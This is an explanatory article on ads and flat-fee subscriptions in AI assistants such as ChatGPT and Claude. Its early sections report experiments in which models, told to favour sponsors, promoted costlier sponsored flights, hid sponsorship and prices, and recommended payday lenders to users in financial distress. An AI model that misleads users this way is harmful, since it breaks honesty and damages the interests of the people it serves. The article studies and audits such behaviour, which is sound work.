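| The assistant describes both products | Praising the sponsored one more | Grok 4.1 Fast 93–97%, Claude 4.5 Opus 0–4% |
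| The user might distrust a sponsored tip | Leaving out the sponsorship | 65% on average, GPT-5.1 81–99%, Claude 4.5 Opus 95–100% |
| The sponsored product has a drawback | Leaving out its higher price | 21% on average, GPT-5.1 0–9%, Claude 4.5 Opus 0% |
| The assistant can do the task itself | Recommending a paid service as well | Grok 4.1 Fast 47%, Claude 4.5 Opus 25%, GPT-5.1 0% |
| The sponsored service is harmful | Recommending it anyway | Claude 4.5 Opus 0–1%, all others tested at least 60% |

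The third, fourth and fifth rows count only replies that mentioned the sponsored flight. In the sixth row, the task was a maths problem and the sponsors were study services. Every model solved the problem, so none sent the user to a sponsor instead of helping.

Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's model did well on every test. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never sent a user in financial trouble to a payday lender, which charges very high rates for short-term loans. But when it mentioned the sponsored flight, it nearly always failed to say that the flight was sponsored. GPT-5.1 never advertised the study services, but it recommended the payday lenders 71% of the time, even though the prompt asked it to promote them only when necessary for the user's benefit.

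Telling models to act only for the customer didn't reliably help either. When Wu and colleagues tried this, most models shifted towards the cheap flight, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini still often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time.

### Richer and poorer users

The models recommended the expensive flight 64% of the time on average to users who seemed well off, based on details such as their occupation, and 49% of the time to users who seemed disadvantaged. The gap was large for Gemini 3 Pro and tiny for Claude 4.5 Opus.

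To find out what the models were responding to, Wu and colleagues varied the user's wealth and the company's commission, then fitted this equation:

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β × (cheap fare − sponsored fare) ÷ wealth + γ × commission in dollars

Here α is the model's baseline tendency to recommend the sponsored option, β is the weight it gives to the user's cost, and γ is the weight it gives to the company's income. Suppose the sponsored fare is $1,300 and the alternative is $600. The extra $700 is 14% of the wealth of a user with $5,000 but 0.35% for one with $200,000, so for a given β, the extra cost counts forty times as much against the sponsored fare when the model advises the poorer user.

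Most models had a fairly high α and responded more consistently to the user's wealth than to the commission. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, found the same pattern when they repeated the test on the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% moved its recommendations by at most 7 points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 moved them by about 80.

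The models therefore behaved much like employees who do as the company asks unless the customer would obviously suffer. The profit motive comes from whoever at the company writes the instruction, not from the model. Sparing poorer users is better than exploiting them, but a rich traveller who pays $700 extra for an equivalent flight has still received bad advice. In the test where the user had already chosen an airline, some models did the reverse and brought up the sponsored flight more often for poorer users. With step-by-step reasoning, Llama 4 Maverick mentioned it to 53% of disadvantaged users and 31% of privileged ones.

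### A short request that removes the effect

Maier and colleagues repeated the main experiments on ten models with downloadable weights and two from OpenAI. The ten recommended the expensive flight 46.9% of the time, and the two OpenAI models did so 53% of the time. They then added a request of at most thirty tokens to the user's message, asking the assistant to list every flight in a neutral table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. With that request, the rates fell to 1% for the ten models and zero for the OpenAI models.

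The title credits the table, but the request also tells the model to choose by price, which nearly determines the choice in a test where the options differ mainly in price. Asking the model to disregard any instruction to favour sponsored airlines is a fairer test because it doesn't tell the model how to choose. That request cut the rates to 3.7% and 1.5%, so users can override a soft instruction. Asking the model to act as an independent travel adviser worked less well, leaving the ten models at 20%.

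But users have to know to ask, and most of Salvi and colleagues' participants suspected nothing. A table also helps most when the assistant shows all the options and the user knows what matters. It helps less with a question such as why someone sleeps badly, where there is no list of options to sort, as there is with fares.

Maier and colleagues make an exception for harmful products. Both OpenAI models mentioned payday lenders or loans in all 200 replies to a user in financial distress, and the other ten models did so in 958 of 1,000 replies. The researchers argue that someone in that position won't shop around, so only safety training by the developer would help. This is plausible, but they tested their requests only on flights. They also counted replies by searching for lenders' names and phrases such as "payday loan", so a reply warning against such loans would be counted too. They checked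 30 replies and put the overcount below 2%, but finding no errors in 30 replies can't rule out an error rate of nearly 10%.

The exact percentages in both flight studies are somewhat uncertain because another AI model classified the replies. When Maier and colleagues gave the same flight recommendations to three AI judges, the sponsored rate was 47%, 65% or 71%, depending on the judge. The effect of the table request appeared with all three.

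### What labels can do

Advertising rules usually rely on labels, but labels did little in the book experiment. Sponsored choices fell by 5.7 points, which could have been chance. The researchers had sized their groups to detect differences of about ten points, so a modest benefit remains possible. They suggest that people saw which books were sponsored but didn't realise that the assistant's arguments were part of the promotion.

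*GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier experiment, with 179 people, on a chatbot that worked personalised product mentions into its answers. Even with a disclosure on the screen, 49% of participants noticed no ads. People rated answers with undisclosed ads as more credible and helpful than answers without ads, but found the chatbot less trustworthy and more intrusive when it disclosed the ads. A company that judged its chatbot by such ratings would have a reason to hide its ads.

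In *Monetizing the Conversation*, Zhuang, Chen and Wan (2026) tested text and image ads in several positions around and within a chat, and found no loss of satisfaction or trust. But 63% of US adults said in an Ipsos poll that ads would make them trust AI search results less, according to Search Engine Journal's *Trust In AI Search Could Drop With Ads, Survey Shows*. The poll asked people to predict their own reactions, which they may do badly, while the experiments measured reactions to particular designs over a short period.

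In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a personal dilemma with an assistant that flattered them. A banner warning about the flattery made people trust the assistant slightly less but had little effect on how much they followed its advice.

More specific warnings look more promising. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes an interface that points out an assistant's manipulative tactics. People who used it changed their beliefs less and were much less inclined to think the assistant meant well. For a shopping assistant, the equivalent might be a note saying that the assistant had criticised only the unsponsored books. A company that profits from the steering is unlikely to add such a note, so independent software would probably have to provide it.

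### How much of this applies to ChatGPT

Salvi et al. and Wu et al. told their models to favour sponsors, which OpenAI promises not to do. Their results show what current methods make possible and how readily models would comply if a company changed its policy, but they are not evidence that ChatGPT's answers favour advertisers. According to Portfolio's *Megbízhatunk-e a chatbot ajánlásában, ha közben reklámbevételt termel?* (2026), Wu et al. note that ChatGPT's ads sit outside the text of the answer, so hidden prices or sponsorships of the kind they studied can't yet arise there in the same form.

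The book experiment offers some support for OpenAI's design. The assistant that worked most like ChatGPT's ads listed sponsored books first and described every book neutrally, and it influenced people about as much as a search engine did. The effect was large only when the model itself promoted the sponsored books.

That is also why it may be hard to keep ads separate from answers. Kaiser and Schulze found that visits from ChatGPT ads rarely end in a purchase. Among 102 advertisers with revenue data, 82% recorded no purchases from the ads. According to Kommersant's *ChatGPT не дружит с рекламной выручкой*, they think integrating ads more closely into the answers could bring in more money but would put users' trust in OpenAI at risk.

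The same study found that visits to online shops from ChatGPT's free recommendations fell by about 6–8% after ads began. Shoppers may have clicked on ads instead of links in the answers, or the answers themselves may have changed. Data on visits alone can't distinguish the two.

Ads could also influence answers by accident if the model that writes the answers can read the ads. HealthDay's *AI Health Advice Can Be Influenced By Drug Advertising, Study Warns* (2026) reports that researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai gave 12 models the same clinical cases with and without a labelled drug ad placed just before them. The models chose the advertised drug 48% of the time with the ad and 35% without it. They mentioned the ad in only 30% of the written answers the researchers checked.

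The ads mostly shifted the models' choices between reasonable treatments and generally failed to get them to recommend inferior or unproven products. ConsumerAffairs' *Drug ads can influence AI treatment recommendations, study finds* reports that in an earlier version of the study, the recommendations of Google's models changed most, followed by OpenAI's, while Anthropic's changed comparatively little.

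ChatGPT's separate ad box avoids this problem only if the answering model doesn't read the ad's text. The "Ask ChatGPT" option on ads, described in Adthena's *Chatgpt Ads Breakdown* (2026), deliberately connects the ad to the model by letting users ask about the advertised product. Someone who uses it presumably wants the model to read the ad, but the ad could still influence the model's answers to later questions in the same chat.

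### An audit of answer independence

The most direct test would put the same shopping questions to ChatGPT with ads on and off. Free users can turn ads off, so auditors could open identical Free accounts and switch ads off in a random half. This would be better than comparing Free accounts with Plus accounts, because paying users may get a different model. Emma Lurie and colleagues have already used 91 simulated accounts to study who sees ChatGPT's ads, and found that lower-income users were more likely to see them, according to Communicate's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. Simulated accounts would also work for comparing answers.

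ChatGPT's replies vary even when nothing else changes, so the auditors would first need to measure that variation, which they could do by splitting the ad-free accounts into two groups and comparing them. *Ads for Agents* (2026), an audit of ads in the tools that AI agents use, combines such a comparison with a permutation test. For ChatGPT, the auditors would shuffle the "ads on" and "ads off" labels among the answers thousands of times. If shuffling rarely produced a gap as large as the real one, chance would be an unlikely explanation.

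The simplest outcome to compare is the mention rate. *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026), an audit of brands in AI search engines, defines it as the share of answers that name a brand at least once. The book experiment is a reason to also measure how many words each brand gets and how many warnings the answer attaches to its competitors, since an advertiser could gain a good deal without ChatGPT naming it more often.

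Auditors would need many answers to detect a small effect. If ad-free answers name an advertised brand 20% of the time, an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 22% would require about 6,500 answers with ads and as many without, at the usual 5% significance threshold. Detecting a rise to 21% would require about 25,600 of each, and both figures grow if answers to the same question resemble one another. Collecting large samples is feasible, since SE Ranking collected its 50,000 prompts in one day, according to Search Engine Journal. Only 26% of those prompts returned an ad, so getting 6,500 answers with ads would take about 25,000 prompts.

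In a second test, the auditors would wait until an ad appears or the user chooses "Ask ChatGPT", then ask a related question in the same chat and compare the reply with one from a chat that had no ad. In a third, they could work with a retailer that advertised only in randomly chosen weeks. If ChatGPT recommended the retailer more often in those weeks, even to accounts without ads, then paying OpenAI would be affecting the answers.

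These tests would still miss a bias in the model that affects every account. Auditors could ask each new version the same questions and see whether it recommended more products, but the answers wouldn't show why. For that they would need OpenAI's internal records, including what the company rewarded in training and whether the people who chose between versions had seen the ad revenue from each. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) notes that most audits of online platforms have to be done from outside because of legal limits and because the platforms don't cooperate.

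## Are users better off with ads or with fees?

Whether ads leave users better off depends on both the harm they might do and what people would get without them. In January, OpenAI announced its ad plans alongside the wider launch of ChatGPT Go, which costs $8 a month in the US. It argued that who gets powerful AI will shape whether the technology "expands opportunity or reinforces the same divides". OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) describes ads as a way to "democratize access to the best AI", because they support the free and low-cost plans. In a January post on X, quoted in *OpenAI Flips the Switch*, Sam Altman wrote that many people "want to use a lot of AI and don't want to pay", and he was hopeful that ads could sustain free access for hundreds of millions of them.

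This is a strong argument if the alternative is a fee for everyone. Only about one in twelve of ChatGPT's weekly users pays, so even a low fee would probably drive away many of the rest. But ChatGPT had a free plan for more than three years before it had ads, paid for by subscribers and investors. The realistic alternative to ads is a free plan with tighter limits, which OpenAI already gives to free users who turn ads off. For someone who would never pay, the benefit of ads is the looser limits, and OpenAI decides how much looser they are.

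Ads also can't yet cover OpenAI's computing costs. *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives an estimate of more than $9 billion for those costs in 2025, including both paying and non-paying users. OpenAI reported a $3 billion run rate for its ads this month, a third of that estimate, and its computing has roughly tripled each year since 2023. Ads may still fund a better free plan than OpenAI would otherwise offer, but only if the company chooses to spend the money on it. Economists have tried to work out when a company would do so, and whether users end up better off.

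### When some users overrate ads

*Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare* (Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues, 2025) models a platform that offers entertainment and can charge users a fee, show them ads or do both. The ads are for a product that suits only some people. They are informative because the product is more likely to look good to someone it suits, but it also looks good to some people it doesn't suit. Careful users know how often this happens, while naive users underestimate it, perhaps because they don't realise how closely the platform has matched the ad to them.

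Suppose a sleep supplement suits 30 people in 100. An ad makes it look good to all 30, and also to half of the other 70, which is 35 people. The supplement therefore looks good to 65 people and suits 30 of them. A careful user who finds the ad convincing puts the chance that it suits them at 30 in 65, or 46%. A naive user who thinks a product only ever looks good to people it suits is 100% sure. The general formula is:

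belief after a convincing ad = qφ₁ ÷ [qφ₁ + (1 − q)φ₀]

Here q is the share of people the product suits (0.3), φ₁ is the chance that it looks good to someone it suits (1), and φ₀ is the chance that it looks good to someone it doesn't suit (0.5). A naive user does the same calculation but sets φ₀ too low, in this case at zero.

The mistake makes naive users far more valuable to the advertiser. Among 100 careful users who see the ad, 65 now put the chance at 46% and 35 know the supplement isn't for them, so the average belief is still 30%. Because the model assumes that purchases rise in proportion to belief, the ad moves sales towards the right people without adding any. Among 100 naive users, the average belief rises from 30% to 65%. Advertisers in the model pay only for the extra sales to naive users, so the platform designs its ad-funded plan for those users.

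Naive users lose because the platform keeps adding ads until these users feel barely better off than if they had stayed away. They overestimate how useful the ads are, so by that point they are actually worse off. Some also buy a product that doesn't suit them.

Careful users can lose without seeing an ad, because the seller charges everyone the same price. Suppose the first jar of the supplement is worth $10 to someone it suits, each further jar is worth a dollar less, and a jar costs $1 to make. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance it suits them values the first jar at $3. If everyone thinks this, the seller makes the most profit at $2 a jar. Now suppose a tenth of the buyers are naive and the ad convinces 65% of them. The most profitable price rises to about $2.24, so the careful majority pay 12% more.

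In this model, a platform with no competitors charges a subscription fee equal to the full value of its entertainment, which leaves users exactly as well off as if the platform didn't exist. With ads, both careful and naive users end up worse off than that. A platform run purely for its users' benefit would still show a few ads to careful users, because the information is useful, and fewer to naive users, although the naive users would ask for more.

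Competition helps less than one might expect. Ads convince different people that different products suit them, so two sellers of identical products can both keep their prices up instead of undercutting each other until neither makes a profit. Competition between platforms reduces the number of ads, but each platform still gains by making its ads as persuasive to naive users as it can.

Acemoglu and colleagues also use the model to study taxes on ads. Since naive users would always pick the plan with more ads, the best a government can achieve is a single plan for everyone, with a moderate number of ads. This requires taxing ads above that number and subsidizing the seller and the platform. A flat tax on all ad revenue is simpler and makes users better off if it is high enough to push the platform towards subscriptions. A lower tax might take a share of the platform's income without changing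 the ads. The paper doesn't estimate how high the tax would have to be.

How far this applies to ChatGPT depends on how many of its users are naive in this sense, which nobody has measured. Naive users may also become careful after an ad leads them to a disappointing purchase, which makes heavy advertising less profitable in an extension of the model. Acemoglu and colleagues say their framework suits social media and streaming better than search services, where people mainly want an answer and have no choice of plan. ChatGPT is in between, since its users want answers but can also choose among several plans. Most of them are probably on the free plan because they don't want to pay, not because they think its ads are informative.

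### Facebook without ads

Facebook is the best place to study how ads affect users, because researchers have been able to remove them. In *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,810 US users who installed a browser extension on their computers. After a six-week baseline, the extension hid most ads for 413 users, while 414 others saw their normal feeds. For another 538, it replaced each ad it could with one Facebook had chosen for someone else. The remaining 445 were the control group for the replacements.

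Hiding ads made little difference to how much people used Facebook. They saw 82% fewer ads and spent 6% more time there, an increase of about 40 seconds a day. The increase wasn't statistically significant in the main analysis, but it was in two others that gave less weight to extreme values. Dividing 6% by 82% gives 0.07, so a 10% increase in ads would reduce the time people spend on Facebook by less than 1%.

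Badly matched ads seem to have discouraged people from using Facebook more than ads in general did. After about 19 weeks, people shown ads chosen for others were spending 13% less time on Facebook than their control group. This suggests that users get some value from well-matched ads, or at least that irrelevant ones annoy them.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues treat ads as a price that people pay in attention, and Facebook seems to adjust how many ads each person sees. About one item in eight in the average feed was an ad, but the share varied a good deal between users. People whom the researchers predicted to be less sensitive to ads saw more of them, much as a shop might charge more to customers who are less sensitive to price.

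The researchers then simulated a Facebook that charged a fee and had no ads. Its profits were about the same as with ads, but people used it less and were worse off. The researchers measured this by consumer surplus, which is what a service is worth to its users, judged by their own choices, minus what they pay for it. When the simulation offered both versions, about 17% of users chose to pay, and the overall results hardly changed.

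The profit comparison depends heavily on how much users would pay to keep Facebook. In surveys, participants had said how much money they would need to give it up for four weeks, which is usually a far larger amount. Based on earlier research, the researchers assumed in the simulation that people would pay 5% of that amount, so someone who would need $30 to leave would pay $1.50 to stay. If people would really pay 10%, the best fee and the profit from it would roughly double while ad revenue stayed the same, and subscriptions would be much more profitable than ads.

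The result for users depends less on that number, but it's also less surprising. Hiding the ads had no measurable effect on how much people valued Facebook. If ads do users almost no harm and the content stays the same, users will almost certainly be better off with a free service with ads than with one that charges a fee. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues state that they hold content quality constant.

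### Nine years of the same test

A browser extension can't show how ads affect people over many years, and that may matter. In a 21-month experiment on the music service Pandora, users were about three times as sensitive to ads as a one-month test would have suggested. In a test running since 2013, Facebook has kept a random 0.5% of its users almost free of ads from the day they sign up. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2024), in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, surveyed 53,166 people in 13 countries, some from this group and some who saw ads as usual.

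The researchers asked each person whether they would stop using Facebook for a month for an amount picked at random from nine between $5 and $100. To encourage honest answers, they told people their choices might be carried out, and they carried out some of them. The median user without ads valued a month of Facebook at $31.95, and the median user with ads at $31.04. The 91-cent difference could easily be chance. Allowing for statistical error, ads might lower the value by as much as $3.06 a month or raise it by up to $1.25.

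Four of the seven authors worked for Meta, Facebook's owner, and had a financial interest in it. A fifth worked there during the research, and the other two had received unrestricted gifts from the company. Outsiders couldn't have run this experiment without Meta, but the company benefits from a finding that its ads don't bother people. The Beknazar-Yuzbashev study makes the result more credible because it didn't need Meta's cooperation and also found no effect on how much people valued Facebook, though its sample was much smaller.

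A result of "no significant difference" doesn't rule out a meaningful loss to users. The possible loss of $3.06 a month is nearly fifteen times the 21 cents a month that ChatGPT's ads bring in per weekly user. The two services are too different for a direct comparison, but a study this large could still miss a harm bigger than the revenue from the ads that caused it. The survey also reached only people who were still using Facebook, so if ads had driven away those who disliked them most, the remaining respondents would be more tolerant of ads. People with ads did spend 9.4% less time on Facebook in the week before the survey.

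### What removing the ads leaves in place

Both experiments removed ads for some Facebook users, but everyone still used a product that Meta had designed around advertising, the source of nearly all its revenue. If that had led Meta to favour posts that keep people scrolling, both groups would have seen those posts, and comparing the groups would not measure the harm. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues take this possibility seriously and cite earlier work, some of it their own, on how pursuing engagement can lead platforms to promote toxic content.

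An experiment that hid the ads in ChatGPT would show how much they annoy people. But like an audit that compares accounts with and without ads, it would miss any change that ad revenue had caused in the model that everyone uses.

The experiments also don't measure any effect of ads on the price of the advertised goods. A user without ads shops at the same stores as everyone else, so if ads have pushed up the price of the sleep supplement, both groups pay more. Acemoglu and colleagues discuss the nine-year experiment and conclude that the annoyance of seeing ads may be a small part of the harm ads do, and that most of it may come through their effects on whole markets. That would make their model consistent with the experiment, but it isn't evidence that ads raise prices.

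A deeper problem is that both experiments rely on what users think Facebook is worth. Ads make the naive users in Acemoglu and colleagues' model worse off, but these users believe the ads help them. If such people answered the Facebook survey, they would report no harm from ads and might even say that Facebook was worth more with ads. Researchers therefore can't use such a survey to distinguish harmless ads from ads that successfully mislead people.

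How much people value a product can also differ from how much it benefits them in the long run, even when they understand the product. Someone who has tried and failed to spend less time on Facebook might ask for a lot of money to give it up for a month, even though they would be glad afterwards that they did.

### Who gains when an AI company adds ads

The Facebook studies hold the service constant, but the access argument depends on ads making it better. Ji, Xu and Feng (2026), in *Monetizing Intelligence*, model an AI company without competitors that sets the quality, ads and price of each plan together. Quality here covers things such as how capable the model is and how many messages a user gets, and more of it costs more to provide. A user's benefit from a plan is:

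benefit = θ × q × (1 − δα) − price

Here θ is how much the user cares about quality, from 0 to 1, and q is the quality supplied. The ad intensity α runs from 0 for no ads to 1 for the maximum, and δ is the share of quality that ads destroy at maximum intensity. Ads could reduce quality by biasing the answers, making people trust the answers less, or making people reluctant to share details that the assistant needs. Ji and colleagues cite a survey of 1,000 US users of AI assistants in which 27% said ads would make them less willing to use personalisation.

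Without ads, the company gives the less interested half of its users nothing useful, even if they would pay a little. A good cheap plan would tempt premium subscribers to switch, and the company would lose more by cutting its premium price to keep them than it would earn from the cheap plan.

Ads can change this calculation, because the company's ad revenue from each user is:

ad revenue = λqα + r(α − α²/2)

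The first part grows with the quality of the service, at a rate set by λ, and the second comes from showing ads at all, whatever the quality. The first part grows because a better assistant presumably understands more about what the user wants and can match ads more closely. If λ is large enough, the company gains by giving low-paying users a better assistant.

In one of Ji and colleagues' examples, ads at maximum intensity reduce quality by 60% (δ = 0.6), λ is 0.2 and r is 0.15. Under their formulas, users then fall into four groups.

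| Users, starting with those who care least about quality | Their plan once the company adds ads | Compared with fees alone |
|---|---|---|
| First 25% | Maximum ads and no useful service | No change |
| Next 42% | Maximum ads and a useful service, for a small fee | Better off |
| Next 18% | Some ads and lower quality than before | Worse off |
| Last 15% | No ads and the same quality as before | Worse off |

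The people in the last group see no ads and get the same service as before, but they pay more for it. With fees alone, the company had to keep its premium price low enough that subscribers wouldn't switch to a middle plan. Ads make the middle plans worse, so the company can raise the premium price, by between 5% and 8% in this example. The same effect could occur with ChatGPT Plus without any visible price rise, because the increase in the model is relative to what the company would have charged without ads.

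In this example, the access argument is right about the second group, many of whom would otherwise get nothing. But users as a whole lose about a sixth of their consumer surplus, because the higher prices and worse plans at the top outweigh the gains lower down. The company gains more than its users lose, so OpenAI has a reason to choose ads whether or not they are good for users overall.

The gains for the second group depend entirely on λ, because they require ads to bring in more revenue when the free assistant is better. If λ were zero, the company would still show ads to people who pay nothing, but it would keep the money and have no reason to give them a useful service.

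Ji and colleagues assume this, and point to Google and Microsoft, which use the content of conversations or AI answers to choose ads. That makes the effect plausible but, as they acknowledge, doesn't establish it. A thorough answer could instead make the ad below it less effective, which would give the company a reason to hold quality back.

Cheaper computing would be good for everyone in the model. The company would offer a better assistant with fewer ads, more people would get a plan without any, and no user would be worse off. Falling costs would weaken the case that free users need to see many ads, though the company's total ad revenue could still rise because each remaining ad would appear beside a better assistant.

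### Why a moderate limit can beat a ban

Ji and colleagues also consider a cap on the intensity of ads. Fewer ads would always be better for users if the company kept its plans the same, but it redesigns them in response, and the cap gives it less reason to provide a good service to people who pay little.

They give an example in which ads do more damage (δ = 0.9) but also earn more from better quality (λ = 0.5). With ads capped at 78% of the maximum intensity, consumer surplus is about 55% higher than with no limit and 18% higher than with a ban. The cap helps so much because at maximum intensity only 10% of the assistant's quality gets through to the user. At 78%, about 30% does, so an assistant with the same underlying quality is three times as useful.

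The improvement also benefits people who pay more. When the cheap plans get better, premium subscribers have more reason to switch, so the company has to offer them a better deal to keep them. A ban on ads would help premium subscribers in the same way, but it would also remove the revenue that made it worthwhile to serve the lowest-paying users. A moderate cap keeps some of that revenue while preventing the worst harm.

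The result doesn't always hold, even within the model. Whenever some users get no useful service, as in the four-group example, putting a slight limit on previously unlimited ads makes users worse off in total, because more people at the bottom lose their service. In that example, a complete ban would be better for users overall than unlimited ads, but most of the second group would lose their service. Even in the example that favours a cap, lowering it well below 78% makes users worse off overall, though going all the way to a complete ban makes them somewhat better off again.

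The right limit depends on numbers that nobody has measured for a real assistant. It seems unlikely that a labelled box below the answer destroys 90% of the answer's usefulness, or even 60%. Ads inside the answers could do far more damage, which would strengthen the argument for a limit. The model still shows that anyone proposing a ban, such as the one for minors now before the US Senate, should also ask what the company would do to its free plan.

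### Why the papers disagree

The papers reach different conclusions largely because they start from different assumptions.

| | Acemoglu and colleagues | Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, simulations | Ji and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do users judge ads correctly? | Some overrate them | Assumed, since their own valuations count | Yes |
| Who goes without if there is a fee? | Nobody, in the main model | People who would pay less than the fee | People who care least about quality |
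| Does ad funding change the quality of the service? | No | No | Yes |
| Do ads raise the price of the advertised product? | Yes | Not considered | Not considered |
| What is better for users? | Fees | Ads | Ads for some, fees for others |

The most important question is probably who would lose access under fees. All users in Acemoglu and colleagues' main model value the entertainment equally, so the platform can set a fee that everyone is willing to pay, and no one needs ads to get access. This assumption also makes their tax look better than it might be in practice. If a tax pushed OpenAI from ads to subscriptions, many free users could lose part of their service, and the main model leaves out that loss.

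Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues include people who won't pay a fee in their simulation, and they also count the harm to the remaining users, since a social network gets worse when people leave. An assistant is nearly as useful to someone whose friends don't use it, so a fee for ChatGPT would do less harm to the people who paid it than a fee for Facebook would. The simulation also leaves out what Meta spends on each extra Facebook user, which is very little, whereas each ChatGPT reply uses computing power that someone has to pay for.

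Ji and colleagues come closest to describing ChatGPT, with its mixture of plans, ads and limits, but they assume that users know exactly what each plan is worth to them. If some users overrated ads, as Acemoglu and colleagues describe, the second group's gain would be smaller than it appears. The group would still include people who gained a useful assistant, but some of them would also buy things they didn't need, at prices the ads had helped to raise.

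For people who would never pay, the access argument is therefore convincing if the ads stay separate enough from the answers to do little damage and the company gives free users more because of them. Outsiders could check the second condition because OpenAI is introducing ads at different times in different countries. Ads started in the United States in February, the company announced the next group of countries in May, and 31 European countries followed at the end of August. Outsiders could compare how the free plan's message limits and models changed when ads arrived in a country with how they changed in countries still waiting. If OpenAI sets the same limits everywhere, this comparison would show no difference, and the company would have to publish figures on what free users gained.

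## Does a flat fee reward giving users less?

People who pay a flat fee for ChatGPT Plus or Claude Pro see no ads, but each question they ask adds to the company's costs but not its revenue. The company therefore profits most from subscribers who never use the assistant.

A flat fee can work in the user's favour, because it gives the company no reason to prolong a conversation. In the insurance example, settling the dispute in one session instead of ten saved the company 18 cents. But the company could also increase its profit by capping the number of sessions, using a cheaper model, or keeping subscribers who have forgotten that they are paying. Paying doctors a fixed sum per patient creates a similar temptation to do too little.

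How strong the temptation is depends on renewals. Suppose a subscriber pays a monthly fee F, uses n sessions a month that cost the company c each, and renews each month with probability r. Over the whole subscription, the company can expect:

profit = (F − c × n) ÷ (1 − r)

If r is 95%, the average subscription lasts 20 months. The table starts from that rate, the $20 fee, and the 2 cents per session from the insurance example. It shows what happens if the company cuts a subscriber's use by a third.

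| Sessions a month | Monthly profit now | Monthly profit after the cut | The cut pays if the renewal rate stays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | $19.40 | $19.60 | 94.9% |
| 300 | $14 | $16 | 94.3% |
| 900 | $2 | $8 | 80% |
| 1,200 | −$4 | $4 | 0% |

For people who use 300 sessions, the cut loses the company money if it lowers the renewal rate by even one percentage point. For those who use 900, almost a fifth could leave each month and the company would still make more money than without the cut. It would gain if anyone who uses 1,200 left. The company can save very little on light users, so it gains most by keeping them subscribed. It could do that by making the assistant more useful or more habit-forming, or by relying on people forgetting to cancel.

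### Subscribers who stop using what they pay for

The best-known evidence on unused subscriptions comes from gyms. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), DellaVigna and Malmendier followed 7,752 members of three New England health clubs over three years, using billing records and a log of every visit. Members who chose a monthly contract at more than $70 went 4.3 times a month on average. They paid over $17 a visit, when a ten-visit pass would have cost them $10 a visit. Four in five would have saved money by paying per visit, and the average member overpaid by about $600 out of $1,400. These price comparisons cover only the 14% of the sample whom the researchers classed as unsubsidised.

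Optimism seems to explain much of this. Members expected to make 9.5 visits a month but made 4.17. They waited an average of 2.31 full months after their last visit to cancel, paying about $160 at $70 a month. Some people may buy a flat contract to push themselves to exercise, but that wouldn't explain why they keep paying after they stop going. DellaVigna and Malmendier favour overconfidence as the explanation, though they accept that pressure from sales staff could account for most of their findings.

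AI subscribers could be making the same mistake. At the metered prices for Opus 5.5, a question that requires the model to read 2,000 tokens and write 500 costs 1.8 cents, so $20 a month would buy about 1,100 questions, or 37 a day. Someone who asks fewer would pay less at metered prices. This comparison makes metered pricing look better than it is, because long chats use more tokens and subscriptions include other features. Still, 37 questions a day is a lot, and only the companies know how many subscribers ask that many.

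*Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) uses US card data on 635,021 subscriptions to ten popular services to study what subscribers do when they have to think about renewing. When a bank replaces a payment card, the customer typically has to give the service the new details, which turns an automatic renewal into a decision. All ten services lost subscribers much faster in the month when the card changed.

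To put a value on this, they built a model in which a subscriber has probability λ of reconsidering the subscription each month. Their estimates of λ averaged 0.18 and ranged from 0.04 to 0.50 across the services. At 0.18, someone who had lost interest for good would make four or five unwanted payments on average before cancelling. Inattention raised the sellers' revenue by an average of 87% compared with a world in which everyone reconsidered every month, and the increase ranged from 14% to more than 200% across the services. In a second model, where people notice the charge but find cancelling a nuisance, the average increase was 120%. Making subscribers choose again every six months would remove a little under half of the extra revenue in either model.

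These estimates take the original subscribers as given. Some people who know they are forgetful will avoid automatic renewal, and in a field experiment with a European newspaper, fewer people signed up when renewal was automatic. Strulov-Shlain, in a *Discussion* of the paper, agrees that much of the revenue comes from people who would rather not be customers, but thinks it unclear how bad this is without knowing why they don't cancel. The data end in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. People are more likely to forget an assistant they subscribed to for a single project than one they use every day, and the estimates vary too widely across the ten services to guess where ChatGPT or Claude would fall.

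A company can also make leaving harder on purpose. In September 2025 Amazon settled a US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) case alleging that it had enrolled millions of people in its Prime subscription without their consent and knowingly made it difficult to cancel. Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. WTTW's *Amazon to Pay $2.5 Billion to Settle FTC Allegations* reports that members had to confirm on three pages that they wanted to leave, a process the company internally called "Iliad", after the Greek poem about the long siege of Troy.

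The FTC alleged that Amazon executives rejected clearer designs between 2017 and 2022. Inside Retail's *Amazon fined $2.5 billion for duping Prime members* reports Amazon's reply that the settlement largely requires it to keep changes it had already made, and that it offers substantial value to many millions of loyal members. Both accounts could be true, since a company with a good product can still profit from making it hard to cancel.

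### Limits that subscribers can see

AI agents have made heavy users like those in the table much more common. At metered prices, the 80-cent job described earlier would use up a $20 fee in 25 runs, and an agent can complete that many in a day. Anthropic introduced weekly limits in the summer of 2025 because some people were running its coding agent, Claude Code, around the clock, according to Engadget's *Anthropic hit with lawsuit over its Claude Max usage limits* (2026).

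In April 2026 Anthropic stopped covering outside agents such as OpenClaw under its flat-fee plans. Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, said subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools". International Business Times' *Anthropic Shifts Claude AI to Pay-As-You-Go Pricing for Third-Party Tools* reports that some organisations were getting thousands of dollars' worth of computing from subscriptions that cost far less. If that figure is based on metered prices, it overstates Anthropic's loss, because those prices include a profit margin. Still, the restriction fits the incentive a flat fee creates, because heavier use raises the company's costs without raising its revenue.

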